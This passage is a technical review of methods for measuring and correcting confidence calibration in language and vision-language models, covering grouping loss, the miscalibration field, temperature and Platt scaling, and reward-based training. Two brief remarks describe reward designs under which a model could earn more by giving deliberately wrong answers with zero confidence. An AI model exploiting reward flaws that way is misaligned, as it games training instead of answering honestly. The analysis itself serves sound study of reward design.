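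*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to group questions without existing labels. One is to cluster the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place questions with similar meanings close together. The other is to have a language model tag each question by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. Tags are easy to understand and extend, but they take extra computation for every new question, and their quality depends on the model that assigns them. Clustering takes less computation, but someone has to work out what the questions in each cluster have in common.

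Tags can also describe the model's reasoning, as in the computer-security example. Fedorova and colleagues read samples of the reasoning, wrote diagnostic questions about it, and had a language model answer them for every response. In six topics, among answers with initial confidence above 0.9, a standard correction left the confidence score too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't. The method might also work for multimodal models that write out their reasoning.

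Clustering and tagging don't use information about which answers were correct, so they reveal miscalibration only if their groups happen to coincide with it. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried a decision tree that does use this information. It repeatedly splits the questions by their embeddings, choosing splits that separate questions with similar confidence but different accuracy. The tree found underconfident groups that splits by properties such as popularity and nationality had missed.

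They used the tree to estimate the grouping loss, which is the average squared difference between the accuracy at a confidence level and the true probability that a particular answer at that level is right. In the earlier example, accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 was 0.95 for photographs and 0.65 for charts, so the grouping loss is at least 0.15² = 0.0225, even though the calibration term of the Brier score is 0.

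A tree can only give a lower bound on the grouping loss, because errors still cancel within any group it fails to split (*Beyond calibration*, 2022). For the birth dates, the estimate was just 0.0021, despite the differences between nationalities. *Beyond calibration* also applied the method to image classifiers and found that one, ConvNeXt, had a larger grouping loss than calibration loss.

### The miscalibration field

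Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate the calibration error at every input instead of starting from groups. They define the miscalibration field as

δ(x) = E[ correctness − confidence | input = x ]

This is the signed gap at a single input x.

One answer says little about this value. At a confidence of 0.80, a right answer gives a difference of +0.20 and a wrong one gives −0.80, whatever the true gap is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore average the differences over nearby questions whose correct answers are known:

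δ̂(x) = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = exp(−d_i² / σ²)

Here r_i is correctness minus confidence for question i, d_i is its distance from x, and σ controls how fast the weights shrink with distance. This formula averages these differences over similar inputs, whereas smooth ECE averages them over answers with similar confidence.

Suppose σ is 1 and there are three labelled questions near x, each answered with a confidence of 0.80:

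| Distance from x | Weight | Answer | Correctness − confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | wrong | −0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | right | +0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | right | +0.20 |

The weighted average is −0.47, which suggests that the model is very overconfident at x. With only three neighbours, this could easily be chance. The estimate becomes less noisy as the total weight of the neighbours grows.

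### Learning which inputs are close

The estimate depends on how one measures distance between questions. The language model's own embeddings tend to place questions on the same topic close together, even if the model is overconfident on some and underconfident on others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to reposition the questions so that those with similar calibration errors are close together. They train it to maximise the average of δ̂², because a local average like δ̂ is far from zero only where neighbouring errors have the same sign.

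Suppose a model answers 20 questions with a confidence of 0.80 each. It gets 6 of 10 chart questions and all 10 photograph questions right, so its overall accuracy is also 0.80. If the network puts all 20 questions in one place, every local average of accuracy minus confidence is 0. If it puts the charts far from the photographs, the local averages are −0.20 for charts and +0.20 for photographs, and the average square is 0.04.

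However, the network could do even better by placing every question far from all the others. Each local average would then be that question's own difference, +0.20 or −0.80, and the average square would be 0.16. This arrangement would only record which answers happened to be wrong, so it would be useless for new questions.

A penalty prevents this. The network minimises

−(1/n) Σ δ̂(x_i)² + λ (1/n) Σ max(0, m_min − m_i)²

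where n is the number of questions, m_i is the total weight of the questions around question i (including its own weight of 1), m_min is the smallest total that escapes the penalty, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, m_i is 10 when charts and photographs are in separate places, and 1 when every question is alone. With m_min set to 10, the first arrangement has no penalty and the second has a penalty of 81λ. In their experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set m_min to 20.

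They still have to choose σ and λ without knowing the true field. For each candidate setting, they add δ̂ to the model's confidence on separate validation questions and compute the Brier score. On average, the Brier score is lowest when confidence equals the true probability of being right, so the best setting should be the one whose correction lowers the score most.

### Tests with a known answer

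In one simulation, 10,000 points fell into three clusters. The model was overconfident in one, calibrated in another and underconfident in the third, with a miscalibration of at most about 0.245. The overall reliability diagram still looked nearly perfect. The method used only the points' positions, the confidences and the outcomes, yet its estimates of miscalibration on held-out points had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

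Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also simulated 25 fields that varied in waves. The method recovered most of them well, but did worse when the waves were both weak and narrow. Choosing the settings by Brier score usually gave a correlation close to that of the best possible settings, with a median loss of 0.008. The losses were 0.41 and 0.56 for two of the weakest fields, so the method is least dependable when miscalibration is mild.

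### Twelve language models

The main test used 12 text-only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They had 1 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice exam questions: MedMCQA (medicine), MMLU (many subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. Confidence came from token probabilities, and the network took the model's internal activations as input.

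For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers marked an overconfident region, where δ̂ was below −0.05, and an underconfident region, where it was above 0.05. In 18 combinations, the smooth ECE of the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give inconsistent figures for the size of these regions. They report that the worse region held 41% of test items on average across the 18 combinations, with a median of 49.8%, but their results for the individual combinations average only 26%, and the largest is 48.3%. Many of the regions are large on either set of figures, but for the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, the worse region held only 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions.

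A search for badly calibrated regions will find some by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six combinations, and evaluated the resulting regions on the real test data.

| Dataset and model | Extra smooth ECE in worse region | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
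| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real search did better in all six cases. This is good evidence that the regions are not just noise, but the Qwen3-8B result shows that a difference of 0.06 is not convincing by itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the structure that remains after shuffling to random fluctuations. Another likely cause is that shuffling makes high-confidence answers look overconfident and low-confidence ones underconfident, so the search may split the questions by confidence. Repeating the real search from different random starting points gave similar fields, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98.

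The search found a region that was worse calibrated than the whole test set in 80% of the 48 combinations when it used the learned distances, compared with 58% when it used the models' original embeddings. With the original embeddings, it mostly found that a model was overconfident in general.

The regions also didn't match the recorded categories well. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, each region contained questions from different subjects, so a report by subject would have missed much of the pattern.

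### Correcting confidence with the field

Adding δ̂ directly to a confidence could push it below 0 or above 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoid this with the following rule:

new confidence = f − f × tanh(α|δ̂|) if δ̂ is negative

new confidence = f + (1 − f) × tanh(α|δ̂|) otherwise

Here f is the original confidence, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and α, fitted on the validation questions, sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 1, an original confidence of 0.80 and a δ̂ of −0.47, the new confidence is 0.45. If δ̂ were +0.47, the new confidence would be 0.89.

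They compared the local correction with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a fitted accuracy that never falls as confidence rises. Both of these methods make the same adjustment to all answers with the same confidence. Both improved calibration overall, but their results within the over- and underconfident regions were inconsistent, and they often worsened calibration for answers that were already well calibrated. The local correction improved calibration in both regions without worsening it for the well-calibrated answers. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the estimated field varied most.

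This comparison favours the local correction because the same field defines both the correction and the regions used to judge it. The improvement is real, since the test questions were new, but a fairer comparison would also use groups defined another way, such as by exam subject.

### What a test on images would need

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test any multimodal models. Their method should in principle work with the internal activations of an open model such as Qwen3-VL, taken after it has read the image and the question. For a closed model, one would need embeddings from another model, which may not contain the information that separates well-calibrated from badly calibrated answers.

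The amount of labelled data is another obstacle. The smallest of the four text datasets had about 12,000 questions, whereas IsoBench has 1,887. The method also needs outcomes that are clearly right or wrong, so free-text answers would first need a marking rule. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models partly because their confidence varies widely. Many multimodal models state nearly the same confidence for every answer, so their fields could look quite different.

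Even a correct field doesn't explain why a region fails. Someone still has to inspect the questions in that region and use new data to check any pattern they notice.

### Searching for errors instead

For images, researchers have mostly built tools that look for groups with many errors. Domino, an influential example, converts each image into an embedding with a model such as CLIP, then clusters the images into 25 groups by embedding, true label and predicted label. It reports the clusters where the mix of true labels differs most from the mix of predicted labels, and names each one with the phrase whose embedding fits it best.

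Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they already knew which group the classifier did badly on. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, the name it ranked first for the group was exactly right about as often. These tests covered classifiers of images and medical signals, not models that write answers.

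Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *HiBug2* that clusters of embeddings often mix unrelated properties, and cite nonsensical cluster names such as "a photo of setup by banana". Their software has a multimodal model propose properties of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, then tag every image. It then searches for combinations of tags with low accuracy, ignoring any with fewer than ten images. They found about 500 such groups for CLIP, although some are probably due to chance because the minimum is so low.

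*GH-ESD* (2025) links suspected failures to specific image regions, then tests those failures statistically. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses automated search to find failures in multimodal models and sorts them by the cognitive skill each question requires.

A high error rate is not the same as miscalibration, as three hypothetical groups show:

| Group | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error rate | Signed gap |
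|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Charts | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Photographs | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.20 |

A search for errors would flag the handwritten notes, even though the model's average confidence on them matches its accuracy. It would treat charts and photographs alike, although the model is underconfident on photographs and overconfident on charts, where it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies.

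Domino's ranking could probably be adapted to find miscalibrated clusters. It adds up the absolute differences between the shares of true and predicted labels in a cluster. With correctness in place of the true label and confidence in place of the predicted one, the sum would be twice the absolute value of the signed gap. That sum would be 0 for the notes, 0.18 for the charts and 0.40 for the photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test this use.

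Reading through confident mistakes has a similar limitation. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that most wrong answers with confidence above 0.40 came from misperceived or invented visual details. This helps in deciding what to test next, but measuring calibration would require grouping answers by a property that can be seen before the model answers, such as small objects or poor lighting, and including the right answers too.

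Searching for groups with high error rates is a reasonable substitute for searching for miscalibrated groups when a model's confidence barely varies, as with GPT-4.1, because the groups with the highest error rates are then also the most overconfident. The two searches could find different groups for a model like o3, whose confidence falls on harder questions.

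## Do methods that improve average calibration also help the worst groups?

Methods that improve average calibration often help the worst-calibrated groups too. Many models are overconfident on almost everything, so lowering all their confidence scores brings confidence closer to accuracy for most groups. But a correction based only on the confidence score can't fix both groups when one needs higher scores and another needs lower ones. Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence is more flexible, but it helps some groups more than others and makes calibration worse for some.

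### Temperature and Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits a curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities. For a confidence c, the score is usually the log-odds z = ln(c / (1 − c)). The new confidence is

σ(a × z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The numbers a and b are the values that make the observed right and wrong answers in a labelled set most probable. The model does not change. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. In that case a is written as 1/T, where T is the temperature.

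Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to each of 100 labelled answers and gets 75 right. The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20 and those of 0.75 are 1.10, so the fitted temperature is 2.20/1.10 = 2. The same temperature lowers a confidence of 0.60 to 0.55.

If the model is right on only 40 of 100 answers at 0.60, temperature scaling fails, because dividing positive log-odds by T can never take them below 0, which is a confidence of 0.50. Platt scaling can fit both levels. With a = 0.84 and b = −0.75, it turns 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.60 into 0.40. (For multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling divides the raw score of every option, so the lower limit with four options is 0.25.)

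Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective correction they tested on image and document classifiers, even though it fits only one parameter.

### What a function of confidence cannot repair

Both methods give two answers with the same confidence the same new value. Suppose that at some confidence level a model's accuracy is a₁ on one group and a₂ on another, and that the correction replaces this confidence with v. Then

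|a₁ − v| + |a₂ − v| ≥ |a₁ − a₂|

for any v, so at least one group will be off by half the difference in accuracy or more. In the earlier example, with an accuracy of 0.95 on photographs and 0.65 on charts, any new value leaves one group off by at least 0.15, which is the error both groups had to begin with.

Recalibrating on an uneven mix of questions can worsen calibration for the smaller group. For example, if a model has an accuracy of 0.95 on 900 labelled questions about photographs and 0.65 on 100 about charts, its overall accuracy is 0.92. Recalibration that raises every confidence from 0.80 to 0.92 reduces pooled ECE from 0.12 to 0. Calibration error on photographs falls from 0.15 to 0.03, but overconfidence on charts grows from 0.15 to 0.27. Temperature scaling similarly worsened calibration on dark photographs and on the classes left out of CLIP's fine-tuning.

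These methods can also fail when groups have different confidence levels, because the fitted function normally rises with confidence. If a model has a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.90 on photographs, but a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.60 on charts, correcting both would require mapping the higher confidence to the lower value, which a rising function cannot do. A strictly rising function also preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change AUROC.

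None of this matters much if every group is overconfident by a similar amount. A single correction can then help all of them.

### Recalibration on medical images

The most thorough test of recalibration for multimodal models comes from medicine. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions about medical images: VQA-RAD, the English part of SLAKE, and VQA-Med-2019. The table shows agreement confidence, based on 20 sampled answers per question.

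| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56% | 0.86 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0.94 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 0.95 | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55% | 0.77 | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 0.81 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55% | 0.77 | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43% | 0.64 | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47% | 0.75 | 0.285 |

All eight models were overconfident, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Byun and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model of the same family 15 times, and the larger one was better calibrated in eight comparisons and worse in seven. Changing the prompt didn't consistently help either, and when the researchers sampled answers, asking for step-by-step reasoning multiplied the number of generated tokens by 20 to 50.

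Recalibration worked much better. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. Isotonic regression reduced it slightly more. When measured with equal-mass bins, ECE after Platt scaling was still about 0.10 on both types of question. Some of that is probably noise, because each evaluation used only a fifth of the data.

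These results are weaker evidence about groups than they seem. Byun and colleagues appear to have fitted the corrections separately for closed and open questions, which is already a simple correction by group. The two types started with such different errors that one shared correction would probably have left the model underconfident on closed questions and overconfident on open ones. The main results also pool the three benchmarks, so they don't show whether confidence became reliable on each kind of scan.

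### Adding a signal of visual hallucination

A correction can treat two answers with equal confidence differently if it uses a second piece of information. Byun and colleagues used a score for visual hallucination, meaning an answer that the image doesn't support. Their method samples ten answers with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy, then calculates from the meanings of the answers how uncertain the model is about the image. The new confidence is

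σ(a × c + b × h + d)

where c is the original confidence, h is the hallucination score, and a, b and d are fitted numbers. Suppose a = 4, b = −2 and d = −2, and two answers both have a confidence of 0.90. The one with h = 0.2 gets a new confidence of 0.77, and the one with h = 1.2 gets 0.31.

This raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 across all eight models, and by 0.073 on open questions. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open questions, AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.742. Calibration error was about the same as with Platt scaling.

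The gains were inconsistent on closed questions, where the hallucination score correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.20, against −0.48 on open questions). Replacing it with the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" raised the AUROC for closed questions by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A second signal that helps with one group may therefore add almost nothing for another.

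Most of the method's benefit comes from the first 10 to 25 labelled examples, but it needs 20 extra answers for every question. It would help a badly calibrated group only if the hallucination score differs between that group and the rest. Byun and colleagues tested this only for groups defined by question type.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by stating a confidence of 1 every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

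reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64.

This reward favours honest probabilities. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q = p. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states a confidence of 0.7 and 0.40 when it states a confidence of 1. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

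Some penalties that favour honesty lack this second property. A logarithmic penalty also makes q = p the best choice, but an honest answer with a 0.5 chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a way for a model to avoid the accuracy requirement.

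Damani and colleagues tested the Brier reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, using HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the usual reward, the model had an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, the same ECE it would get by always stating a confidence of 1. With the Brier reward, its accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%, and its ECE was 0.03.

The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six datasets not used in training, average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the usual reward, and 0.21 after training with the Brier reward. An ECE of 0.21 is still seven times the error on HotpotQA.

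### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

Xiao and colleagues adapted this approach to multimodal models. Their method, VL-Calibration, trains a model to describe what it sees, reason from the description, and then state a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r. The confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If v is 0.2 and r is 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.55. A low result makes sense here because sound reasoning from a misread chart usually leads to a wrong answer.

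Training the visual confidence is difficult because nobody has labelled which descriptions are right. Xiao and colleagues estimate a substitute in three steps:

1. They cover a random 80% of the image and measure how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
2. They measure how spread out those probabilities are when the whole image is visible. A small spread suggests that the model is not torn between several readings.
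3. They subtract the logarithm of the spread from the logarithm of the change, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The reward penalizes the squared difference between this score and the model's visual confidence. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the score separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, so it is informative but much less reliable than a correctness label. The score is also relative, because the rescaling compares each description with others in the same training batch and gives an average one 0.5, even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are right. The visual confidence is therefore not trained to be a probability on its own.

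Xiao and colleagues also break the guarantee behind the Brier reward by giving the Brier penalty for the answer twice the weight of correctness. Leaving aside the visual term, an answer with honest confidence p then has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. If the best guess has a 0.25 chance of being right, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn more. This doesn't seem to have done much harm, because accuracy rose on all 13 benchmarks, but equal weights would be safer.

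### Large average gains, uneven by benchmark

VL-Calibration reduced the mean ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B over 13 benchmarks from 0.421 to 0.098. Training the same model with the Brier reward and a single confidence reduced it to 0.167. Merely splitting the confidence in two barely helped (0.164), so most of the additional gain came from the visual score. For Qwen3-VL-8B, mean ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071. (The paper's text gives the starting value as 0.204, which doesn't match its tables.)

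The table shows the ECE on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 4B, before | 4B, Brier reward | 4B, VL-Calibration | 8B, before | 8B, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL-39K (held-out questions) | 0.622 | 0.113 | 0.026 | 0.460 | 0.033 |
| Geo3K (geometry) | 0.773 | 0.159 | 0.073 | 0.734 | 0.056 |
| MathVision | 0.794 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.428 | 0.094 |
| LogicVista (logic) | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.308 | 0.109 |
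| MMMU-Pro | 0.474 | 0.340 | 0.335 | 0.518 | 0.220 |
| CLEVR | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.332 | 0.029 |
| A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

After training, calibration error was lowest or nearly lowest on held-out questions from ViRL-39K, which also supplied the training questions. MMMU-Pro improved least among the badly calibrated benchmarks. The 4B model's ECE on MMMU-Pro was 0.335, more than three times its average after training, and the visual score made almost no difference there.

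The 4B model was already well calibrated on CLEVR and A-OKVQA. Training it with the Brier reward made its calibration worse on both, although its average calibration error fell by more than half. Xiao and colleagues write that VL-Calibration reduces ECE on A-OKVQA from 0.112 to 0.017, but 0.112 is the ECE after training with the Brier reward. Compared with the original model, VL-Calibration reduces ECE only from 0.022 to 0.017.

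The figures for the original models may also exaggerate the gains. The original 4B model got 51% of Geo3K right, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.49 of its ECE of 0.773, and the rest must come from underconfidence. The same problem occurs on ViRL-39K and, for the 8B model, on six of the 13 benchmarks. Yet Xiao and colleagues describe the original 4B model as consistently overconfident. One possible explanation is that their script counted unreadable confidence values as low ones. The comparison with the Brier reward, 0.167 against 0.098, is probably a better guide to what the method adds.

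### Does the trained confidence depend on the reasoning?

Yang and colleagues argue that VL-Calibration may achieve its low ECE by learning success rates for easy and hard questions. The results by benchmark are consistent with this. The trained 4B model was right about equally often on MathVision (48%) and MMMU-Pro (46%). Its average confidence was at most 0.65 on MathVision, but about 0.79 on MMMU-Pro if it was overconfident throughout. It may have learned to lower its confidence on competition mathematics but not on academic questions in other subjects.

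Yang and colleagues hid the model's reasoning, looked for hesitation, and also replaced one part of its output at a time to see whether its confidence changed. When they replaced the image description, the distribution of confidence stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases for the original 4B model and 82% to 90% for the trained one. When they replaced the answer, it stayed nearly the same in 58% to 72% of cases for the original model and 78% to 89% for the trained one.

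The result for descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that wrote the replacements was told to keep them consistent with the image and preserve the answer. Confidence should not change much when one correct description replaces another. If the substituted answers really differed, the result for answers is harder to defend, because they can't all be equally likely to be right.

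Yang and colleagues also propose a trajectory-grounding score in two forms. One form, the self score, is the model's average confidence when it can see its own reasoning minus its average confidence when all of that reasoning is hidden. The self score fell from 0.043 to −0.012 for the 4B model and from 0.079 to −0.018 for the 8B model. The 95% interval for the trained 4B model (−0.037 to 0.013) includes zero.

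A model that uses its reasoning well could get a self score near zero, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on half its answers and 0.5 on the other half when its reasoning is visible, and 0.7 on all of them when the reasoning is hidden. If the model is calibrated in both cases, its average confidence equals its accuracy both times, and the self score is exactly 0, even though hiding the reasoning changed every confidence by 0.2. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, would be a better measure.

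The pair score avoids this problem by comparing a good output with a version that has one planted error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The average drop in confidence was small for the original models (0.059 for 4B and 0.084 for 8B) and smaller after VL-Calibration (0.053 and 0.065).

The planted errors in descriptions and reasoning were subtle. They changed a median of less than 2% of the words, and another multimodal model picked out the faulty version only 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The final answer also stayed right in those cases, so there was little reason for confidence in it to fall. But this doesn't justify the trained model's visual confidence, which is supposed to concern the description itself.

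Two results also suggest that the trained model's confidence reflects more than a memorised success rate for each benchmark. For the 4B model, average AUROC within benchmarks rose from 0.524 to 0.763. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Still, the higher AUROC could come from recognising hard questions within a benchmark, and a missing image is much easier to notice than a misread one.

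Tests on other material provide the best support for the criticism. On samples from MM-Vet, which combines several visual skills, and GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, the trained 4B model had a higher ECE than the original:

| Benchmark | 4B, before | 4B, VL-Calibration | 8B, before | 8B, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.317 | 0.352 | 0.405 | 0.344 |
| GQA | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.246 |

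The 8B model improved, but far less than on the main benchmarks. These results roughly fit confidence based on learned success rates, which would be accurate on familiar kinds of question and unreliable on others. A model can be calibrated without using its written reasoning, but it may then have little to correct its confidence when the questions change.

### Reading confidence from a frozen model

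*Separating Capability from Confidence* introduces DualRead, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activations instead of training the model to state it. DualRead first trains the model only to answer correctly, then freezes it. Small networks learn to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. One uses the activations from just before the model starts to write. Others use those from after the answer is complete, along with the activations for the parts of the image most similar to the answer. After temperature scaling, DualRead averages the log-odds of the early and late estimates, so estimates of 0.90 and 0.60 combine to 0.79.

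The study trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5-4B, a medical model, on SLAKE and counted how many different confidence values each method produced on 1,061 test questions. After training for correctness alone, Qwen3-VL-2B stated a confidence of 1 on 1,060 questions, and MedGemma did so on all of them. With the Brier reward, both models used only 0 and 1. DualRead gave a different value for every question.

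A model that states only 0 or 1 doesn't express degrees of confidence, so no cut-off can separate the intermediate cases. The Brier reward is supposed to prevent this, but its incentive is weak near the extremes. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, stating 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.81, while stating 1 gives 0.80. This doesn't explain why the models avoided values near 0.5, where stating the true probability increases the average reward much more. Using many distinct values doesn't guarantee good confidence estimates either, since random numbers would also pass this audit.

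On SLAKE, DualRead's values separated Qwen3-VL-2B's correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.952. The early reading, taken before the model writes any reasoning, reached 0.926 on its own, so the image and question contain much of the information about whether the model will succeed. This partly supports the defence of VL-Calibration.

The study also swapped the image for another patient's while keeping the question, and looked at cases where this turned a right answer into a wrong one. DualRead's confidence was lower for the new image in about 78% of these cases, counting ties as half. For the same model's stated confidence, the figure was 52%, close to chance.

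Calibration was much worse on other medical datasets. The table shows ECE for Qwen3-VL-2B, which the study also trained with the Brier reward and with VL-Calibration. The accuracy figures are for the frozen model that DualRead uses.

| Test set | Accuracy | Brier reward | VL-Calibration | DualRead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 64% | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.031 |
| VQA-RAD | 45% | 0.312 | 0.282 | 0.160 |
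| PathVQA | 34% | 0.218 | 0.276 | 0.170 |
| PMC-VQA | 51% | 0.433 | 0.343 | 0.249 |
| OmniMedVQA | 71% | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| ReXVQA | 28% | 0.615 | 0.444 | 0.305 |
| VQA-Med 2019 (64 questions) | 67% | 0.312 | 0.253 | 0.253 |

DualRead had the lowest or joint lowest ECE of the three on every set, including ReXVQA, the worst-calibrated set. But its ECE averaged 0.217 over the six unfamiliar sets, seven times its ECE on SLAKE. A simpler method that reads a single internal state averaged 0.209 on the same sets. For MedGemma on OmniMedVQA, DualRead and the Brier reward had nearly equal ECE (0.376 and 0.377).

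A method can also improve calibration on a whole dataset without improving it on one type of question. On closed questions in VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-2B had an ECE of 0.174 with DualRead, compared with 0.377 with the Brier reward. On open questions, which the model got right only 16% of the time, ECE was slightly higher with DualRead (0.223) than with the Brier reward (0.210), and DualRead's AUROC was 0.554, close to chance.

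## How can confidence be corrected group by group?

Fitting a separate correction for each group can help when two groups need opposite changes, which no single correction can provide. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tried this on Laya, a text-only model that reads a message and a list of options, such as categories of support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. A language model wrote and labelled the 1,065 test items. They grouped the items by type of question and number of options, and fitted a temperature for each group.

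| Group | Items | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed gap | ECE before | Fitted temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.687 | 0.633 | +0.05 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.051 |
| 11 or more options | 270 | 0.722 | 0.947 | −0.22 | 0.225 | 4.20 | 0.059 |
| Ratings | 89 | 0.584 | 0.667 | −0.08 | 0.137 | 1.03 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.960 | 0.843 | +0.12 | 0.154 | 0.47 | 0.068 |

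Before the correction, pooled ECE was 0.073 and the plain average of the four group ECEs was 0.143. The average weighted by group size was 0.107. It exceeds the pooled ECE by about 0.034 because errors of opposite sign cancel when the groups are pooled. The remaining difference of about 0.036 arises because the plain average gives the 25 yes-or-no items as much weight as the 681 items in the largest group. Even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 0.154 on 25 items by chance.

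A single temperature for all items made calibration worse. The best fit was 2.43, which lowers confidence in every group, including the largest, where it was already too low. Pooled ECE rose to 0.173. Separate temperatures lowered it to 0.039, and lowered the average of the group ECEs to 0.073. (Khan and Misri always fitted the temperatures on other items than the ones they scored.)

The benefit was smaller on sets of items that were not used to fit the temperatures. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of the seven sets and applied them to the seventh, the average group ECE fell only to 0.099, and ECE rose on two sets. In the same tests on 33 versions of the model, separate temperatures helped 31 versions when the items were split at random, but only 21 when a whole set was held out.

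An earlier group correction may have caused much of the overconfidence on long lists of options. The released model came with a stored temperature for each group, and on items with 11 or more options the software used 0.5, which raises confidence. The best total temperature for this group is between 1.1 and 2.1, depending on how one treats probabilities that were rounded to zero in the log. If the lower figure is right, the raw scores needed almost no correction.

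A group can also contain smaller groups with opposite errors. Among the items with 3 to 5 options, the model was underconfident by 0.22 on Japanese text and overconfident by 0.15 on Arabic text. No single temperature could correct both errors, although chance explains some of the spread because there were only about 27 items per language.

CALIN is one of the few group corrections that researchers have tested on a multimodal model. It weights GPT-4o-mini's answers by the patient's age and sex.

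### Overlapping groups

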